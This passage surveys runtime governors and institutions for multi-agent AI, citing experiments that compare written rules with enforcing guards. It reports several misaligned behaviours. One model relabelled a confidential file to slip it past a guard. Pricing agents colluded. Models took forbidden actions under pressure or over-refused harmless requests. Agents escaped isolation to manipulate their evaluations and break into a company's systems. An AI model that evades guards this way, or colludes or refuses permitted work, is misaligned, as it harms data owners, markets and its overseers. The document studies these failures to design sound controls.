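A payment that arrives in the same state as the deadline counts as on time. If Ana buys several lots, the monitor needs a separate variable for each.

Before the deadline, an obligation that has not yet been met is neither "fulfilled" nor "violated". Cranefield and Winikoff, in *Verifying social expectations by model checking truncated paths*, require a monitor to reach its verdict without information from later states, even when it reads a complete log afterwards. Suppose Ana bought a lot at noon, asked at one to buy another on the basis of her record, and paid for the first at two. An auditor reviewing the one o'clock request must treat the first debt as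 open, because nobody knew then that she would pay.

The monitor can check the deadline but can't prevent Ana from missing it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe. The monitor can only observe clock ticks, so it can't block the fourth one, and before that tick there is no violation to stop. Schneider had noted that the problem disappears if the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds. A governor can enforce the rule that Ana pays before she sends ten more messages, because it can block the tenth message until she pays.

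The distinction between events a monitor can prevent and events it can only observe is useful when choosing penalties. Basin and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure because it can refuse the login, even though it controls neither the failure nor the clock. Similarly, a market can't prevent a late payment, but it can refuse the buyer's bids for the next three hours.

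### What a monitor gains by editing

Most governors do more than halt an agent. AMELI rejects a single message and lets the agent continue, and the governor Noriega described could supply a default answer when the agent missed a deadline. Ligatti and colleagues compare four kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can halt it or drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can halt it or add actions, and an edit automaton can do all three.

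The main example is a market for apples, where every customer who takes n apples must pay for n. If a customer takes ten apples, the edit automaton holds the action back. If the next action is a payment for ten, it releases both together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. If the customer pays first, the automaton holds the payment, lets the customer browse, and releases both actions once the customer takes the apples. The automaton cannot make customers pay, but it prevents them from getting apples without paying.

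Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any property of individual finite runs. The automaton holds back actions until the whole sequence is acceptable, then releases them. If the sequence never becomes acceptable, it releases only the sequence's longest acceptable initial part.

The gain depends on letting the monitor hold back valid actions until it has seen later ones. Ligatti and colleagues also consider monitors that must pass on each valid action before they look at the next. Under that requirement, all four kinds of monitor can enforce only safety properties if the program may attempt any sequence of actions. A monitor can enforce more if some sequences are known to be impossible, for instance because a tool has already corrected every program, but a market that admits strangers' agents has no such assurance.

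In a fish auction, the governor can't hold back Ana's bid of "mine" until she pays, because the price would keep falling and someone else might buy the box. But the market can accept her bid at once and keep the fish until she pays.

A governor may also be unable to insert some actions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to produce passwords or secret keys, so a governor can't make a transfer from Ana's own bank account if the bank requires a password that only she has.

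## Do governors change what language-model agents do more than written instructions?

Building a governor takes more work than writing a rule into agents' prompts, so a governor needs to achieve something that the written rule does not. In experiments from 2026, governors mainly changed which actions took effect, while written instructions changed which actions agents attempted. In short tasks with one clearly forbidden act, a detailed instruction prevented as many violations as the best governor. But in a simulated market where the forbidden conduct was a pattern that built up over many rounds, a written prohibition made little difference.

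### A confidential file and a better specialist elsewhere

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* reports the first results of POLIS, a research programme that runs experiments on institutions for AI agents. In the main experiment, a language model acting as planner must pass a confidential file, which belongs to an organisation called Alpha, to a specialist who can finish a task. Alpha has its own specialist, but using one at another organisation, Beta, can earn more points. The file may go to Beta only after approval, or after a sanitising step if the file's permission provides for one.

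Sending the file to Beta earns 10 points. The immediate solution inside Alpha earns 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on the scenario, so the researchers could make that way of complying less attractive. Getting approval and then using Beta earns 9. The planner has at most six actions, and if a governor refuses one, the planner can try another.

Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) played each of 96 scenarios under six treatments, which gives 384 episodes per treatment. A program with fixed rules determined whether a violation had occurred, so the scores don't depend on anyone's judgement. The full suite, which also includes smaller studies of wording, role assignments, other models and shared resources, has 5,280 episodes.

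POLIS calls its governors guards. One, called the label guard here, checks the file's current label. The other, the origin guard, checks the permission Alpha originally gave the file and any later approval or authorised sanitising.

| Treatment | Episodes with a violation | Episodes finished without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No institution | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
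| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Detailed written rule and the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Label guard | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Origin guard | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

Without an institution, planners received no rule about outside transfers, so the 46 violations show how often the payoffs alone led them to Beta. They never went to Beta without authority when the inside solution's payoff was also 10, but they did in 20.8% of episodes when it was 2.

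The detailed rule did as well as the origin guard and better than the label guard. It told planners that routine changes to a file, such as summarising, translating or relabelling it, do not lift the restriction. It also told them to use an inside route if there was one and otherwise to request approval or an authorised sanitising step.

That advice may have lowered scores. The detailed rule had the lowest average score of the six treatments, 6.24 points compared with 6.78 for the origin guard, perhaps because planners took a low-scoring inside route when approval would have earned 9 points. The researchers also chose how many points to deduct, for example for blocked actions, and different deductions could change the gap.

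### Attempts and outcomes

No violations occurred under either the detailed rule or the origin guard. Planners never attempted a forbidden transfer under the detailed rule, but they attempted forbidden transfers in 51 episodes under the origin guard, which stopped them all. With no institution, planners broke the rule in 46 episodes, so the guard doesn't seem to have discouraged attempts, even though the planners' prompts described it.

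In 44 of the 51 episodes, the planner went on to finish the task in a permitted way, and in the other seven it did not finish. This is a good result for the guard, because a designer can always prevent violations by ending every risky task, which leaves the work undone.

Nothing stops the transfer if a new model disregards the detailed rule, and attempts that a guard used to block may succeed if planners can send files without going through it. An operator would probably want both the rule and a guard, but POLIS did not test them together.

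Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. A separate POLIS study presented the same tasks in three wordings. Planners with the detailed rule committed violations in 1.7% of episodes, and the origin guard again let none through.

### A guard that relied on a record agents could change

All 22 violations under the label guard came from one type of scenario. A file's label normally matches its original permission, but in these scenarios a routine step could change the label to "allowed" although nobody had lifted the restriction. In one such episode, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the policy blocked the transfer to Beta, relabelled the file and then sent it. The guard checked the new label and let the file through.

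This is a design fault, because the label guard worked as specified. Every action went through the guard, so mediation was complete, but the planner could edit the record the guard based its decisions on. In the earlier payment example, the same fault would let a clerk get around the 10,000-euro limit by changing the amount in a copy of the invoice. The origin guard avoids this fault because only an approval or an authorised sanitising step can widen the permission.

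The researchers built this loophole on purpose, so the experiment measures how often models use such a loophole, not how often real systems contain one. Nobody told the models to look for a way around the guard. DeepSeek V3.2 used the loophole in 18 of its 24 episodes of this type, Mistral Small 4 used it in four, and the other two models never used it.

More capable models did not reliably avoid the fault. In a further test on scenarios where the rule and the payoff strongly conflicted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed violations in 25% of episodes under the label guard and in none under the detailed rule or the origin guard.

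The 22 violations don't show that text works better than code, because the two treatments differed in what the planner knew as well as in what enforced the rule. Prompts under the label guard stated that it "checks every action against the current artifact's visible policy", which points towards the loophole, while the detailed rule included a warning that relabelling changes nothing. POLIS can't separate the effect of this information from the effect of enforcement.

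### What agents infer from a limit

An institution can change agents' behaviour just by publishing a limit. In another POLIS study, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and each submitted one request. The program capped every request at 30, but only some agents knew the cap.

The researchers looked at agents that needed fewer than 30 units and counted requests for exactly 30. Among agents told to maximise their own payoff, the count rose from 0 of 256 with a hidden cap to 7 of 256 with a visible one. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, it rose from 2 to 16. Both counts fell to zero when the researchers added a short instruction to request only what the task needed.

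Few agents reacted to the number, but agents see many such numbers in a market that publishes its specification, as most of the institutions described earlier do. A limit of 10,000 euros on unapproved payments might lead some clerks' agents to propose 10,000 when a smaller payment would be enough. A written instruction is useful here because the governor would allow a payment of exactly 10,000 euros.

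### Replacing the agents under a fixed institution

POLIS varied the institution and ran the same four models under each version. *Where Reliability Lives* describes experiments that also changed the agents while keeping the institution the same. The setting is Copperhollow, a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants draw water, dig ore and haul it. An inhabitant can only attempt an act. The institution checks the attempt against the state of the simulated world, then either adds the act to a permanent record or refuses it and gives a reason.

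The researchers fixed five properties in advance:

- There is one accepted history, and no agent can have a private version of it.
- The institution refuses every invalid attempt and gives a reason in machine-readable form.
- An agent's duties can be recovered from the institution's record alone.
- The institution never accepts the same piece of work twice.
- It never accepts a false claim that a duty is done.

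They then interfered with the agents in four ways. They removed the filter that limited what the original agents, which were ordinary programs, stored in memory. Stored beliefs rose from about 800 to 44,000, and accepted acts per run fell from about 17 to 6. They shut agents down mid-task and restarted them without their memories. They replaced all the agents with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also gave agents false information about a nonexistent load of ore.

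All five properties held every time, but the experiments tested some more rigorously than others. The false information led to 5,455 attempts to act on the imaginary ore, and the institution rejected all of them, so the property about invalid attempts was well tested. The language model made 2,581 claims to have finished a duty, but all of them were true, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the institution would have caught a false one.

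A governor can block an agent's mistake without stopping the agent from repeating it. The institution kept the false information out of its record, but agents set to trust the source still made roughly 900 useless attempts per run, while those set to distrust it made none.

Some agents also learned little from a refusal. When another agent had reserved a resource, the original agents kept trying to use it, 42, 41 and 39 times in three runs, while the language model tried once, once and three times. This suggests language models can make better use of a governor's refusals, although the researchers caution that the model's slower pace might explain the difference.

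Giving agents a reason for a refusal did not always help either. In one comparison, the original agents had 16 acts accepted per run with specific reasons and 24 with only a general failure signal. These agents had no code for using the reasons, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

### Changing the institution under fixed agents

The other half of *Where Reliability Lives* kept the original agents and changed how the institution handled evidence. Saboteurs cut the supports in a mine at night, and when a face collapsed days later, a tribunal had to decide who or what was responsible. The tribunal examined a face closely only if the failure was unexpected. But an alarm about a weak support replaced the earlier reading, so the tribunal couldn't tell a sudden change from an old problem.

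The researchers fixed this with one rule, which made each alarm keep the reading it had replaced. Of 107 verdicts on sabotaged faces, those blaming an innocent party fell from 44 to 4, correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75, and 28 cases stayed unexplained. The agents were the same and no language model took part, so the improvement came from the institution's own record.

This kind of fault can be hard to notice. When the researchers removed half of the stored earlier readings, false verdicts rose from 4 to 39 out of 102, but the total number of verdicts stayed the same. The evidence even looked better on one routine check. An operator who tracked only the number of verdicts would have missed the problem, much as one who counted only the label guard's refusals would have missed the relabelled files.

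The study has no condition in which agents receive only written rules, so it does not support the claim that governors work better than instructions. It supports the older claim that an institution's guarantees can hold whatever goes on inside the agents, but the evidence is limited. Each condition in the experiments on agents had only three runs, all in one simulated world with one language model as the replacement. No agent had an incentive to get around the institution, and none searched for a way to do so.

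### Norms and penalties in repeated markets

The main evidence that instructions can fail comes from repeated markets. In *Institutional AI*'s Cournot experiment, a written prohibition barely reduced severe collusion, while the governance graph made it rare.

Bojja and E (2026), in *Learning to Behave*, also compared norms with and without enforcement. They had two Gemini 2.5 agents compete under five forms of governance in a Stackelberg duopoly, a market in which one firm moves first and the other responds. They called norms alone "cheap talk". Combining norms with penalties that the institution imposed with some probability, and in a form the agents could interpret, improved compliance, and the improvement carried over to a new market.

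This is weaker support for enforcement than the Cournot result. Bojja and E describe the gains only as "directional", meaning that they went the expected way. The rate of predatory conduct was only about 13% without governance, so there was little to improve. They also found that agents settled into a way of behaving early and kept to it, which would make late penalties less useful. But in the Cournot experiment, penalties began only after several rounds, and the firms still ended up colluding much less.

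In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested warnings and penalties in a repeated market where two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the level that economic theory predicts for competing firms. Prices came close to that level when the simulation deducted expected damages for overpricing from the agents' profits. Adding a third seller that set prices at random had the strongest effect, which shows that a designer can sometimes change the market instead of policing it.

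Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), however, found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that GPT-5 Mini agents setting prices in a repeated market were sensitive to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. In the Cournot experiment, by contrast, two copies of the same model colluded more under the written prohibition than without it. A repeated market alone is therefore not enough to make agents ignore instructions.

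### Is it the incentive?

The results may be mixed because agents follow written rules until they can gain enough by breaking them. In POLIS, even when the inside solution earned only 2 points, a planner could get approval and earn 9, just one point less than by breaking the rule. In the Cournot market, dividing the products could raise each firm's profit by about a quarter, and no approved strategy could earn nearly as much.

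*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides a harder test of this explanation. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants for a company. A regulation required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the regulation as a plain requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten models complied in every trial, and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of trials.

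A large saving therefore did not lead most models to break a clear rule. The incentive still matters, because pressure from an employee or a manager's demand to save money led to many violations in other versions of the test. But the size of the incentive alone can't explain why a written rule succeeded in POLIS and failed in the Cournot market.

### Is it one act or a pattern?

The POLIS rule forbids one transfer, and the purchasing rule forbids one choice of supplier, so a model can compare its planned act with the rule and decide immediately. The Cournot prohibition, however, covers dividing a market, and no single production decision does that. A firm that makes mostly one product this round can always treat it as an experiment and plan to diversify later.

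POLIS tasks were also very short. The suite used 10,720 model calls, of which the shared-resource study needed 3,840, one for each of four agents in each of 960 episodes. That leaves about 1.6 calls per delegation episode, so most planners made only one or two decisions. Their initial good behavior had little time to fade, and they had no competitor to imitate.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to treat patterns separately. A prompt can make a sequence of actions more or less likely, but it can't stop one. When an action breaks a rule only because of what happened before it, enforcing the rule requires a run-time check with access to the earlier steps.

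The finding by Keppo and colleagues limits this explanation, because collusion over prices is also a pattern. But a firm that sets prices can comply in any round by charging less. A Cournot firm has to make more of a product that its rival produces more cheaply, and the prohibition did not specify how much more would be enough. Whether a prohibition works may depend on whether an agent can tell from it what to do next. This fits the results, but none of these experiments varied that feature while keeping the incentive and the wording the same.

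### Is it the wording?

Wording has large effects in every setting where researchers varied it. In POLIS, planners violated a restriction 27 times under the short rule and never under the detailed rule, although both rules express the same restriction. Adding the file's original permission to the detailed rule led to seven violations, although it should have helped.

Okamoto and colleagues found that some models follow a rule less reliably when it isn't worded as a command. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 40% when the prompt merely mentioned that the state had enacted a regulation covering large purchases. Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time with both wordings.

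They also found that information about a penalty can reduce compliance. When the prompt stated the requirement but added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash complied in only 34% of trials, though five of the twelve models still complied every time. Some models apparently treated the fine as a price for breaking the rule, as Grossi and colleagues warned that agents able to reason about norms might. A designer who publishes a low penalty and rarely imposes it could therefore see more violations than with a plain prohibition.

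The Cournot prohibition forbids firms to specialise in one product and leave the other to a competitor, but the same text includes an instruction for each firm to choose the quantities that maximise its profit, which repeats the main goal in its prompt. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply, so both instructions to maximise profit encourage the forbidden specialisation. The POLIS rule resolves such a conflict by specifying which permitted route the planner should take.

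An operator also cannot assume that written instructions that work for one model will work for another. *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of language models that help respond to security incidents, added the same policy text to the prompts of two models. The share of runs with a violation fell from 54% to 47% for GPT but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude.

The Cournot result is thus evidence against one particular prohibition. A written instruction that set a minimum output for each product might have worked much better, and a governor could easily have enforced that minimum. A fair comparison would use the same precise rule in both cases, stated in the instruction and enforced by the governor.

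### Adding checks for agents that already know the rules

Most operators would use a governor in addition to instructions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this combination in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent's prompt already contains the airline's policy, but the booking software carries out any correctly formed request, even one the policy forbids. The researchers added four small programs, called gates, that check a request against the policy and the booking records before it runs.

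The share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a larger repeat of the test. Blocking a forbidden act helped the agent succeed because a wrongly cancelled booking would have spoiled the task. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a small test that the researchers did not repeat. It still attempted changes that the gates rejected in 43 of 250 trials.

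Nearly all of the gain came from one gate, which checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. All 161 of its refusals were correct. Only 5% of another gate's refusals were correct, so it mostly blocked permitted requests. The gates added little in a retail version of the benchmark, where the shop's software already rejects forbidden requests.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured gates on the same benchmark and found no significant effect. The benefit seems to depend on which rules a designer enforces and how often agents break them. A governor that enforces a rule nobody breaks prevents no violations, and if it is inaccurate, it interferes with the agents' work.

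### Do newer models make the question obsolete?

The models in these experiments are older or smaller than the leading models of December 2026. The main POLIS study, for example, used small or inexpensive models. Stronger models might follow a written rule more faithfully, or they might be better at finding a loophole in a badly designed guard.

Tests show that somewhat newer models still break written rules under pressure. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests meant to elicit forbidden actions. The model carried out a forbidden action in more than 98% of cases without the policy in its prompt, and in 13% to 15% with it. With the policy, it also refused about 9% of harmless requests. Ordinary users make fewer requests for forbidden actions, so these figures overstate how often the model would break a policy in normal use, but they are relevant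 wherever outsiders can send an agent requests.

*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports a 2026 evaluation of how well agents follow European law on AI and data protection in adversarial scenarios. The best model complied in 70% of cases. In tests of whether models also followed their own makers' usage policies, the share of runs with a forbidden action ranged from 2% for Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3.

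With differences this large, an operator who relies on instructions has to test them again whenever the model changes. An operator with a governor still has to test how many tasks the new model finishes after a refusal. But if the governor checks the right record and agents can't make transfers any other way, replacing the model doesn't change which transfers the governor allows.

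## Who writes the specification, and how can it change while agents are running?

If a fish market posted the rule "bidders must not coordinate", most buyers would know roughly what it meant. A governor can't apply the rule until someone decides which acts count as coordination, over what period, and on whose evidence. Whoever makes those decisions writes part of the rule, even if the market's owners thought they were only asking for it to be translated into machine-readable form.

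### From a sentence to a rule

On the narrowest reading, bidders may not send one another messages about prices. The designer can enforce this by leaving such messages out of the specification, but it won't affect buyers who telephone. A wider reading looks for signs of coordination in the sales record. In an auction with falling prices the record is thin, since it usually contains one bid per box and nothing about what the other buyers would have paid. It can at least reveal two buyers taking turns:

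```
coordinated(X, Y) if
    X and Y are bidders with different owners
    X and Y won the last 10 boxes of hake between them
    neither of them won two of those boxes in a row
```

The number 10 sets the period, in boxes, over which the rule checks for alternating wins. Two independent buyers with equal chances at every box would alternate over four boxes one time in eight, but over ten boxes only one time in 512. A period of four would therefore flag many innocent pairs. With a period of ten, two colluding buyers can divide nine boxes before the rule applies, and they can avoid it entirely if one of them occasionally buys two in a row.

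The other lines contain choices too. The words "different owners" mean that two agents with the same owner count as a single bidder, so nothing they do together counts as coordination. The rule doesn't cover three buyers who take turns. It accepts only the market's own record as evidence, so someone who overheard the telephone call has no way to report it. The designer could add a message for such reports, but would then have to decide who may send one and what to do about a rival who lies.

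Van Binsbergen and colleagues use the legal terms for these decisions. Interpretation fixes what a norm means, and qualification fixes which facts of a case fall under it. Both are subjective, and people may dispute them in court, but once they are settled, a program can assess the case without ambiguity. eFLINT, their language for norms, is meant for software experts. Legal experts are supposed to use a companion notation, FLINT, to break a text into frames with slots for the actor, the object, the interested parties and the results of an act. "Bidders must not coordinate" supplies only an actor and an action, so filling in the frame would at least show which decisions are missing.

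### Specifications drafted by language models

People who know a market well often can't write formal logic. Kouvaras and colleagues therefore had language models write specifications in the Run-Time Event Calculus. Their method, genRTEC, first gives a model the calculus's predicates and syntax, with worked examples. It then lists the actions that agents can take and describes the protocol in English, one part at a time. The model writes the rules for each part, and nobody corrects it along the way.

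The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, five times each, on seven applications. Three were protocols for agents: negotiation over digital goods, voting in a committee, and formal argument. The other four were monitoring tasks for ships, city transport, surveillance video and clinical guidelines. Each application had a version written by hand, with 9 to 32 rules.

The main measure was an F1 score, which is high only if a generated specification finds most of the periods when a fact holds and wrongly reports few others. The facts included agents' powers, permissions and obligations. Kouvaras and colleagues also measured how fast the specification ran and how closely the text of its rules matched the handwritten version, as an estimate of the work needed to correct them.

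In all six applications with data to run on, at least one model achieved a perfect or almost perfect F1 score. Claude's was perfect in negotiation, voting, city transport and surveillance video, and GPT's was perfect in argument. With few exceptions, the best specifications also ran about as fast as the handwritten ones. The errors were of four main kinds:

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
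| "Or" became "and" | a concession in an argument needed to be unobjectionable *and* meet no objection, when either was enough | concessions took effect much less often than they should |
| Missing rule | nothing cleared the votes when a new round began | old votes could affect later decisions |
| Extra argument | the duty to send a payment order to a server also named the merchant | the duty held at the right times, but the program ran much more slowly |
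| Superfluous rules | separate rules ended each status of a motion, which the language does automatically | almost none |

These are good results, but a market couldn't rely on them without further checks. Claude made the "or" error in the argument protocol, where GPT was perfect, so no single model was the safe choice. The researchers could tell which model was right because they had the handwritten version, which a new market wouldn't have.

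Somebody had also already settled many details in their English descriptions. The description of a vote, for example, specifies that a vote counts only while the motion has the status "voting", and that votes reset when the status returns to null. The researchers found that models did better when a description numbered its conditions and flagged terms defined later. The rule "bidders must not coordinate" leaves such details open, so a model given only that sentence would have to choose a reading itself, and the market's owners might never notice that it had.

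### A consistent specification of the wrong rule

Suppose the market's owners decide that a buyer may return a box within an hour if the fish is spoiled *or* the label is wrong, but the specification requires both. A buyer who paid for hake and received fresh cod then can't return it. The model-checking tests described earlier would not reveal the mistake, because returns are still possible, no norm contradicts another, nobody gets stuck, and every obligation can be fulfilled.

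A model checker could find this fault if the designer asked whether a buyer with a mislabelled box can always return it. But the designer has to think of that question, and to base it on what the owners intended, not on the specification. If one language model drafts both the rules and the properties to check, it may misread the sentence the same way both times, and the check will pass despite the fault.

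Kouvaras and colleagues plan to have the language's compiler evaluate each draft and send the model feedback. That may help with structural faults, but it is unlikely to help with the returns rule, which is well-formed with either "and" or "or".

A better test is to have people decide specific cases before they see what the program decides. The returns rule has four cases, because the fish is either spoiled or not and the label is either wrong or not. The two versions of the rule disagree only when there is exactly one fault, so a tester who tried only the cases with both faults or neither would find nothing wrong. eFLINT has a small sub-language for writing test cases, so a lawyer or an auctioneer could supply them and their correct outcomes without reading the rules.

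The owners can't use test cases to settle a disagreement about what a rule covers. For example, if they disagree about whether three buyers who take turns are coordinating, they have to decide that among themselves before anyone can test the rule.

### Shortening a deadline while a debt is pending

Even a correct specification eventually needs changes, and when the operator makes one, some agents will be in the middle of something.

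Suppose buyers have three hours to pay. Ana accepts a lot at noon, and at 13:30 the market shortens the deadline to one hour. The operator has several ways to treat her debt:

| Treatment | Ana must pay by | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule for old debts | 15:00 | a buyer who accepts a lot at 13:31 must pay by 14:31, before Ana |
| New rule for all debts | 13:00 | Ana is half an hour late at the moment the rule changes |
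| New hour, counted from the change | 14:30 | the specification needs a temporary third rule |
| No new buyers until old debts end | 15:00 | the auction may stay closed until 16:30 |

Keeping the old rule is fairest here. Ana may have bid 18 euros instead of 17 because she had three hours to find the money. But two versions of the norm are then in force for a while, so each debt needs a record of which version applies to it.

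Under the new rule, Ana has broken a norm that didn't exist when she could have complied with it. If the market needs the money sooner, it can make debts due at the old deadline or one hour after the change, whichever is earlier. Everyone then has at least an hour's notice, unless their old deadline was sooner, and no one gets more time than before.

Pausing entry avoids mixing the versions. The market stops admitting buyers to the auction, waits for the debts to end, and reopens under the new rule. Someone who bought at 13:29 has until 16:29 to pay, so the wait could last three hours, a long delay when selling fresh fish. If a norm has no deadline, as in ISLANDER's schema for obligations, one buyer who never pays could keep the market closed permanently.

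A new rule should sometimes apply to actions already under way. If a company discovers that its approval rule lets fraudulent payments through, it should apply the corrected rule to pending payments too, because asking for approval again is a small inconvenience for the clerks compared with the money the company could lose.

A designer may choose one of these treatments without realising it. If the specification stores the deadline with each debt, a change in the limit affects only new purchases. If it stores the time of purchase and calculates the deadline from the current limit, changing the limit from 3 to 1 puts Ana in default.

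The designer also has to check the change itself. Suppose the old version lets winners reach the settlement scene through a cashier's room, and the new version replaces that room with another. Winners can always pay under either version alone, but a winner who is in the cashier's room when the change takes effect may have no way out. To find this fault, the designer has to model the old version, the switch and the new version together.

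### Programs that revise the rules

The operator may not know in advance which fine or limit will work, because that depends on which agents take part. Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar therefore proposed autonomic electronic institutions, which adapt their own regulations to keep meeting their goals as agents' behaviour varies.

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, worked out one way to revise fines while agents are running. They simulated a ring road on which each car has a preferred speed and a maximum fine it will pay to drive at that speed. The city council wants short trips and few halted cars. A program observes how often the council achieves these objectives when cars obey the speed limit and when they break it. It keeps separate estimates for light and heavy traffic, with and without an obstacle on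 the road.

The better of their two strategies calculates how far violations have to change. With made-up numbers, suppose the council achieves its objectives 80% of the time when cars obey and 50% when they don't, and half the cars now break the limit. The overall rate is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

If the council wants 70%, the share of violations has to fall to a third, since ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 50% = 70%. The program then uses information about the drivers' budgets to search for the fine that should bring violations closest to that level.

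Four possible fines in each of four traffic conditions gave 256 settings. The strategy needed 4.98 steps on average to find a good enough one. A simpler strategy, which only works out whether violations should rise or fall, needed 14.73. Three search methods that ignored the traffic data needed between 31 and 209.

The program had considerable advantages because it had access to the budget of each type of driver, detected every violation and managed only one norm. A market operator doesn't know how large a fine a language-model trader would accept, and the trader may not respond to fines consistently.

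A more troubling result came from a test with mostly cautious drivers and a very low speed limit. Only ten settings were good enough, and all of them worked only if some cars broke the limit in at least three of the four traffic conditions. The program was searching for a fine low enough to keep the right number of drivers speeding. In a fish market, a similar program might find that turnover is highest when one buyer in ten pays late, and set the fine accordingly. Sellers who read the published norm would still expect payment within the hour. An institution that works best when agents break a norm should change the norm.

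Programs can revise norms as well as fines. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues use records of past behaviour to write and revise prohibitions with conditions and deadlines. They point out that a system's objectives can also change, which can make a previously useful norm ineffective. The program doesn't choose the objectives, so automatic revision shifts authority over the norms to whoever does, which was the city council in the ring road example.

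### Rules with many authors

Sometimes no single party can write the whole specification. In *JustAct*, Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025) consider systems that process medical data for several organisations. Actions in these systems must comply with both EU data protection law and the conditions of particular participants, such as one person's consent to share his X-rays with EU hospitals. In their framework, an agent justifies an action with policy statements and agreements that together permit it. They tested the framework by reproducing usage scenarios from Brane, an existing system for processing medical data.

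Each party can write its own part of the policy, and participants can add statements and agreements while the system runs. A governor in such a system would check the agent's justification, so it wouldn't need a complete list of everyone's rules. Pending acts are still a problem, since Bob might withdraw his consent while a hospital is halfway through analysing his X-rays. Someone also has to decide whose statements count. Bob can consent to the use of his X-rays, but a hospital shouldn't be able to consent for him.

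### Who should have the authority?

In a company that owns all the agents and bears all the losses, the operator can decide on changes to the specification alone. There is also a good case for this in a market, because an operator can test a change, check it, and put it into effect the same afternoon. If an auction gets stuck in the endless loop of ties described earlier, traders would rather have a fix that day than a vote next month. If the fix goes wrong, there is one identifiable party to blame.

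But an operator has interests of its own. A market that earns a commission on each sale might attract buyers by giving them more time to pay, at the sellers' expense. Sellers who read the new version can object or leave, but if all the buyers are in that market, leaving means losing access to them. Ruan (2026) warns in *Governance by Design* that without formal ways to propose changes and make binding decisions, the people who control the infrastructure get what they prefer by default.

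Ruan takes a checklist of sixteen institutions from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, divides each into four functions, and looks for those functions in OpenClaw, a large network of independently run AI agents. Ruan found evidence in public documents for at most 19% of the 64 functions. Ruan calls the checklist an interpretive heuristic, so the percentage is rough, but the gaps were largest in politics and in the preservation of values, the two areas that matter most for who makes the rules.

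Ruan's remedy includes a legislature in which participants can propose and decide on changes, a machine-readable constitution that contains the procedure for amending it, and a body that hears appeals. In an electronic institution, the amendment procedure can be a scene like any other:

```
a0 → a1   a trader proposes a change to version 12
a1 → a1   traders vote
a1 → a2   time-out, if most buyers and most sellers are in favour
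a1 → a0   time-out, otherwise
a2 → a3   staff agent reports that version 13 passes its checks
a3 → a0   staff agent announces version 13 and its starting date
```

The best reason for such a procedure is that it lets traders plan. A buyer who knows that nobody can shorten the payment deadline without a vote and a week's notice can safely bid, counting on having three hours to pay. Traders also find out early when a rule works badly, because their bids fail.

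The separate majorities are necessary because, in a market with thirty buyers and five sellers, the buyers could otherwise vote to delay their payments until next year. They aren't sufficient, because a buyer could register ten more agents as sellers. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that accountability should rest with identifiable people or organisations because agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured. Votes should probably belong to the agents' owners too. The market would then have to verify who owns each agent, which is difficult when owners have a reason to hide it.

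Letting the agents themselves vote is riskier still. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents like these could use a valid amendment procedure to remove the rules that constrain them.

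Some rules should therefore be harder to change than others. Törnberg borrows Elinor Ostrom's distinction between rules for everyday dealings, rules for making collective decisions, and constitutional rules about who holds authority. Traders might amend the payment deadline by a simple majority but need outside consent to change who can vote.

Törnberg's own project illustrates how hard it is to give anyone other than the operator control over the rules. MoltJournal, which Törnberg designed and operates, is a scientific journal for AI research agents, with a versioned, machine-readable constitution and a public log of decisions. It implements five of Törnberg's seven principles for AI institutions, including accountable editors and the correction of published errors. The other two concern human direction of the institution's purposes and the revision of its rules.

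Neither operators nor traders represent the people outside the market. If buyers divide the boxes among themselves, the fishermen's families earn less, and a rule that doesn't detect rings of three may suit every buyer who could vote to change it. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, want people to define and record AI agents' objectives, so that responsibility can be traced to a person, and to keep control of audits. They oppose the usual proposal to control agents by adding more layers of automated controllers, because each layer leaves less room for human decisions. A governor is such a layer, so their argument applies to it.

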